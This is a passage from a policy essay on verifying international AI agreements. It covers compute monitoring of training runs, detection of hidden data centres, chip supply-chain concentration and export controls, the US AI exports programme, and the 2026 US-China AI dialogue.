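6. The developer saves copies of the weights during training. Inspectors repeat a short stretch with the same data and check that they get the same result.
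7. If the records don't match the declaration, inspectors ask for more access, and the other side can impose agreed penalties.

For example, a developer declares a training run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s, which should take 29 days at 40% of top speed. The power records show the chips running at the same load for 45 days. The extra 16 days are enough for another 5.5 × 10^24 operations. The developer may have repeated a failed run or trained a second model, and the inspectors would need more evidence to tell which.

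Even if every step worked, inspectors would learn how much compute a developer had used but not what the model was for. By contrast, an IAEA inspector who finds all of a country's plutonium in place knows that none of it is in a bomb. Compute monitoring could therefore support a limit on size or a promise of advance warning, but not a promise of peaceful use.

*How to Catch a GPU* identifies hidden data centres as the hardest part of the problem. The times in this table again assume that the chips run at 40% of their top speed.

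| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a supermarket | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years |

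Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 chips if its owner isn't hiding it. This estimate rests on a single analysis, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but owners who hid their data centres could probably keep larger ones secret.

MIRI's proposed training limit of 10^24 FLOP would be hard to enforce, because a hidden data centre with 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would be easier to enforce, at least until better training methods made smaller runs just as dangerous.

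Sales records can help, but only if they cover almost every chip. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that more work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even a register that covered 99.9% of the chips would miss about 20,000, enough for two data centres with 10,000 chips each.

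### Better monitoring and fewer possible agreements

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that improving the instruments could make an agreement harder to reach. He begins with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have been reassuring, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

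He expects the same conflict over AI data centres, where commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes may share the same chips. To confirm the size of a training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information would also show how quickly the country could expand its computing in a crisis and where its bottlenecks were.

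Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also lets them infer more from the same records. A series of brief reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored records using AI developed five years later. If the government shares less, the rival becomes less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand more intrusive checks, which make the first government even more afraid of spying.

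This argument rests on nuclear history and general reasoning, since nobody has tried such an agreement for AI. Later test-ban talks were more encouraging. An international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. But seismometers in one country can detect an explosion in another without revealing much else. AI inspectors would need records from inside the data centre, so Daley's concern is more serious for AI.

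He proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can verify what information leaves the building. Researchers have reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not against a hostile state. He also wants the two sides to test methods together before they settle their negotiating positions, and to do so much faster than the nuclear experts did.

Better monitoring would not produce an agreement unless both governments wanted the warning. Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting lead from its next model would have little reason to announce it.

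### Is there anything to withhold?

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that any nuclear-style arrangement would suit AI. They argue that AI has a wide range of uses, that its strategic value has grown gradually, and that it has no essential ingredient that suppliers can withhold. They prefer to rely on standards bodies and existing regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines.

AI's range of uses is a good reason not to expect countries to give it up. It is less of an obstacle to a bargain that offers AI in return for safety rules, because a widely useful technology is attractive to recipients. Since AI's value grows gradually, there is no obvious point at which a recipient has broken its promise. But a small violation is less dangerous when it brings only a small advantage, so inspectors wouldn't need to catch every one.

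The lack of an essential ingredient for AI would be more damaging to such a bargain, since suppliers can't threaten to withhold something anyone can get. Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with plutonium and enriched uranium. But uranium ore is fairly common, and enriched uranium is made in factories, as chips are. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all built enrichment plants despite export controls, though the controls slowed them down, and most other countries never tried.

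Chip production is at least as concentrated as enrichment ever was. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging they need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features, and just three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the supply chain's total value.

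Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary. They argue that export controls encourage the excluded country to make its own chips, so the controls give only a temporary lead. *How to Catch a GPU* considers the supply chain unlikely to disperse in the coming years. These views are compatible, but a treaty would have to last longer than a few years.

China is trying to replace American chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy with a licence is the H200, a second-tier chip. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while the country built its own alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind", but he was defending American policy and giving his impression, so this is weak evidence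 about Chinese production. The low number of orders is better evidence that China wants to do without American suppliers, whether or not it can yet.

Smuggling is another problem. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed, which he describes as a Chinese company, made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. It is unclear how many, if any, were diverted. At an assumed $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, and diverting a thirtieth of them would be enough to fill a 10,000-chip data centre.

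On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would also need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

Suppliers can therefore still withhold chips in very large numbers, but small quantities leak. A cutoff would threaten a country's civilian AI, since its banks and hospitals would need thousands of chips to serve everyone. It would do much less to the army, whose analysts could run a free Chinese model on a few servers. Threatening a cutoff could still work, as the threat to Taiwan's reactor fuel did, because the government would be risking its economy, but carrying it out would hurt civilians first.

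### Lessons from the nuclear comparison

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even when the nuclear policy would fail if applied to AI. The comparison offers ideas for thinking about rivalry, helps people avoid old mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

In 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the United Nations. One of the works in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could make the same objection to O'Keefe's plan for a club whose founders control the chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit China, but thinks the plan would be much weaker without it if China built its own chip industry.

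The same work argues that the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The American and Chinese governments have no comparable agreement on which AI to keep from others.

Hatz also describes a more hopeful study of arms control, which concludes that states might be able to verify limits on AI if they focus on hardware and prepare the methods early. This is consistent with what *How to Catch a GPU* found for large data centres.

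The review's favourable verdict is somewhat circular. Hatz included only works that studied a nuclear case or theory and drew recommendations for AI from it, so researchers who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to be counted. The works show that people can learn from a failed comparison, but not how often one misleads them.

### What the United States offers now

The American SI (Super Intelligence) Exports Program helps companies sell AI abroad. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to take part. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* explains that the selected groups get government help with marketing but no export contract.

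Each group offers a full package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications for particular industries. The companies get faster export licensing and priority access to federal financing, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. From 30 November, companies can also apply to form groups for single deals, and these packages need to include only the parts the customer wants.

The programme aims to persuade foreign governments and businesses to buy American products instead of Chinese ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. None of its announced terms requires a buyer's government to renounce military AI, or even to adopt safety rules like O'Keefe's. Export controls still restrict many sales to military users in countries such as China and Russia. But they mainly limit who can get the chips, and a friendly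 government can use what it buys in its own army.

Some critics want the United States to ask for more. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, rather than approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) had already recommended using chips as leverage in deals with countries that might side with either the United States or China. The United States would find it difficult to attach strict conditions while competing for customers with Chinese suppliers that may not impose any.

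### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that match on these points. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, the first government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. However, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* questioned whether the agreement defined an incident or specified who would be at each end of the channel.

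Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could make both countries' models safer, but neither country would have to give up a model, a weapon or a military use.

The nearest thing to a renunciation is Trump and Xi's understanding at the Shenzhen summit about keeping humans involved in military decisions. It would limit how armies use AI, but they could still use it.

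At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only because they would no longer be the best by then. He did not link the sale to any promise about military AI.
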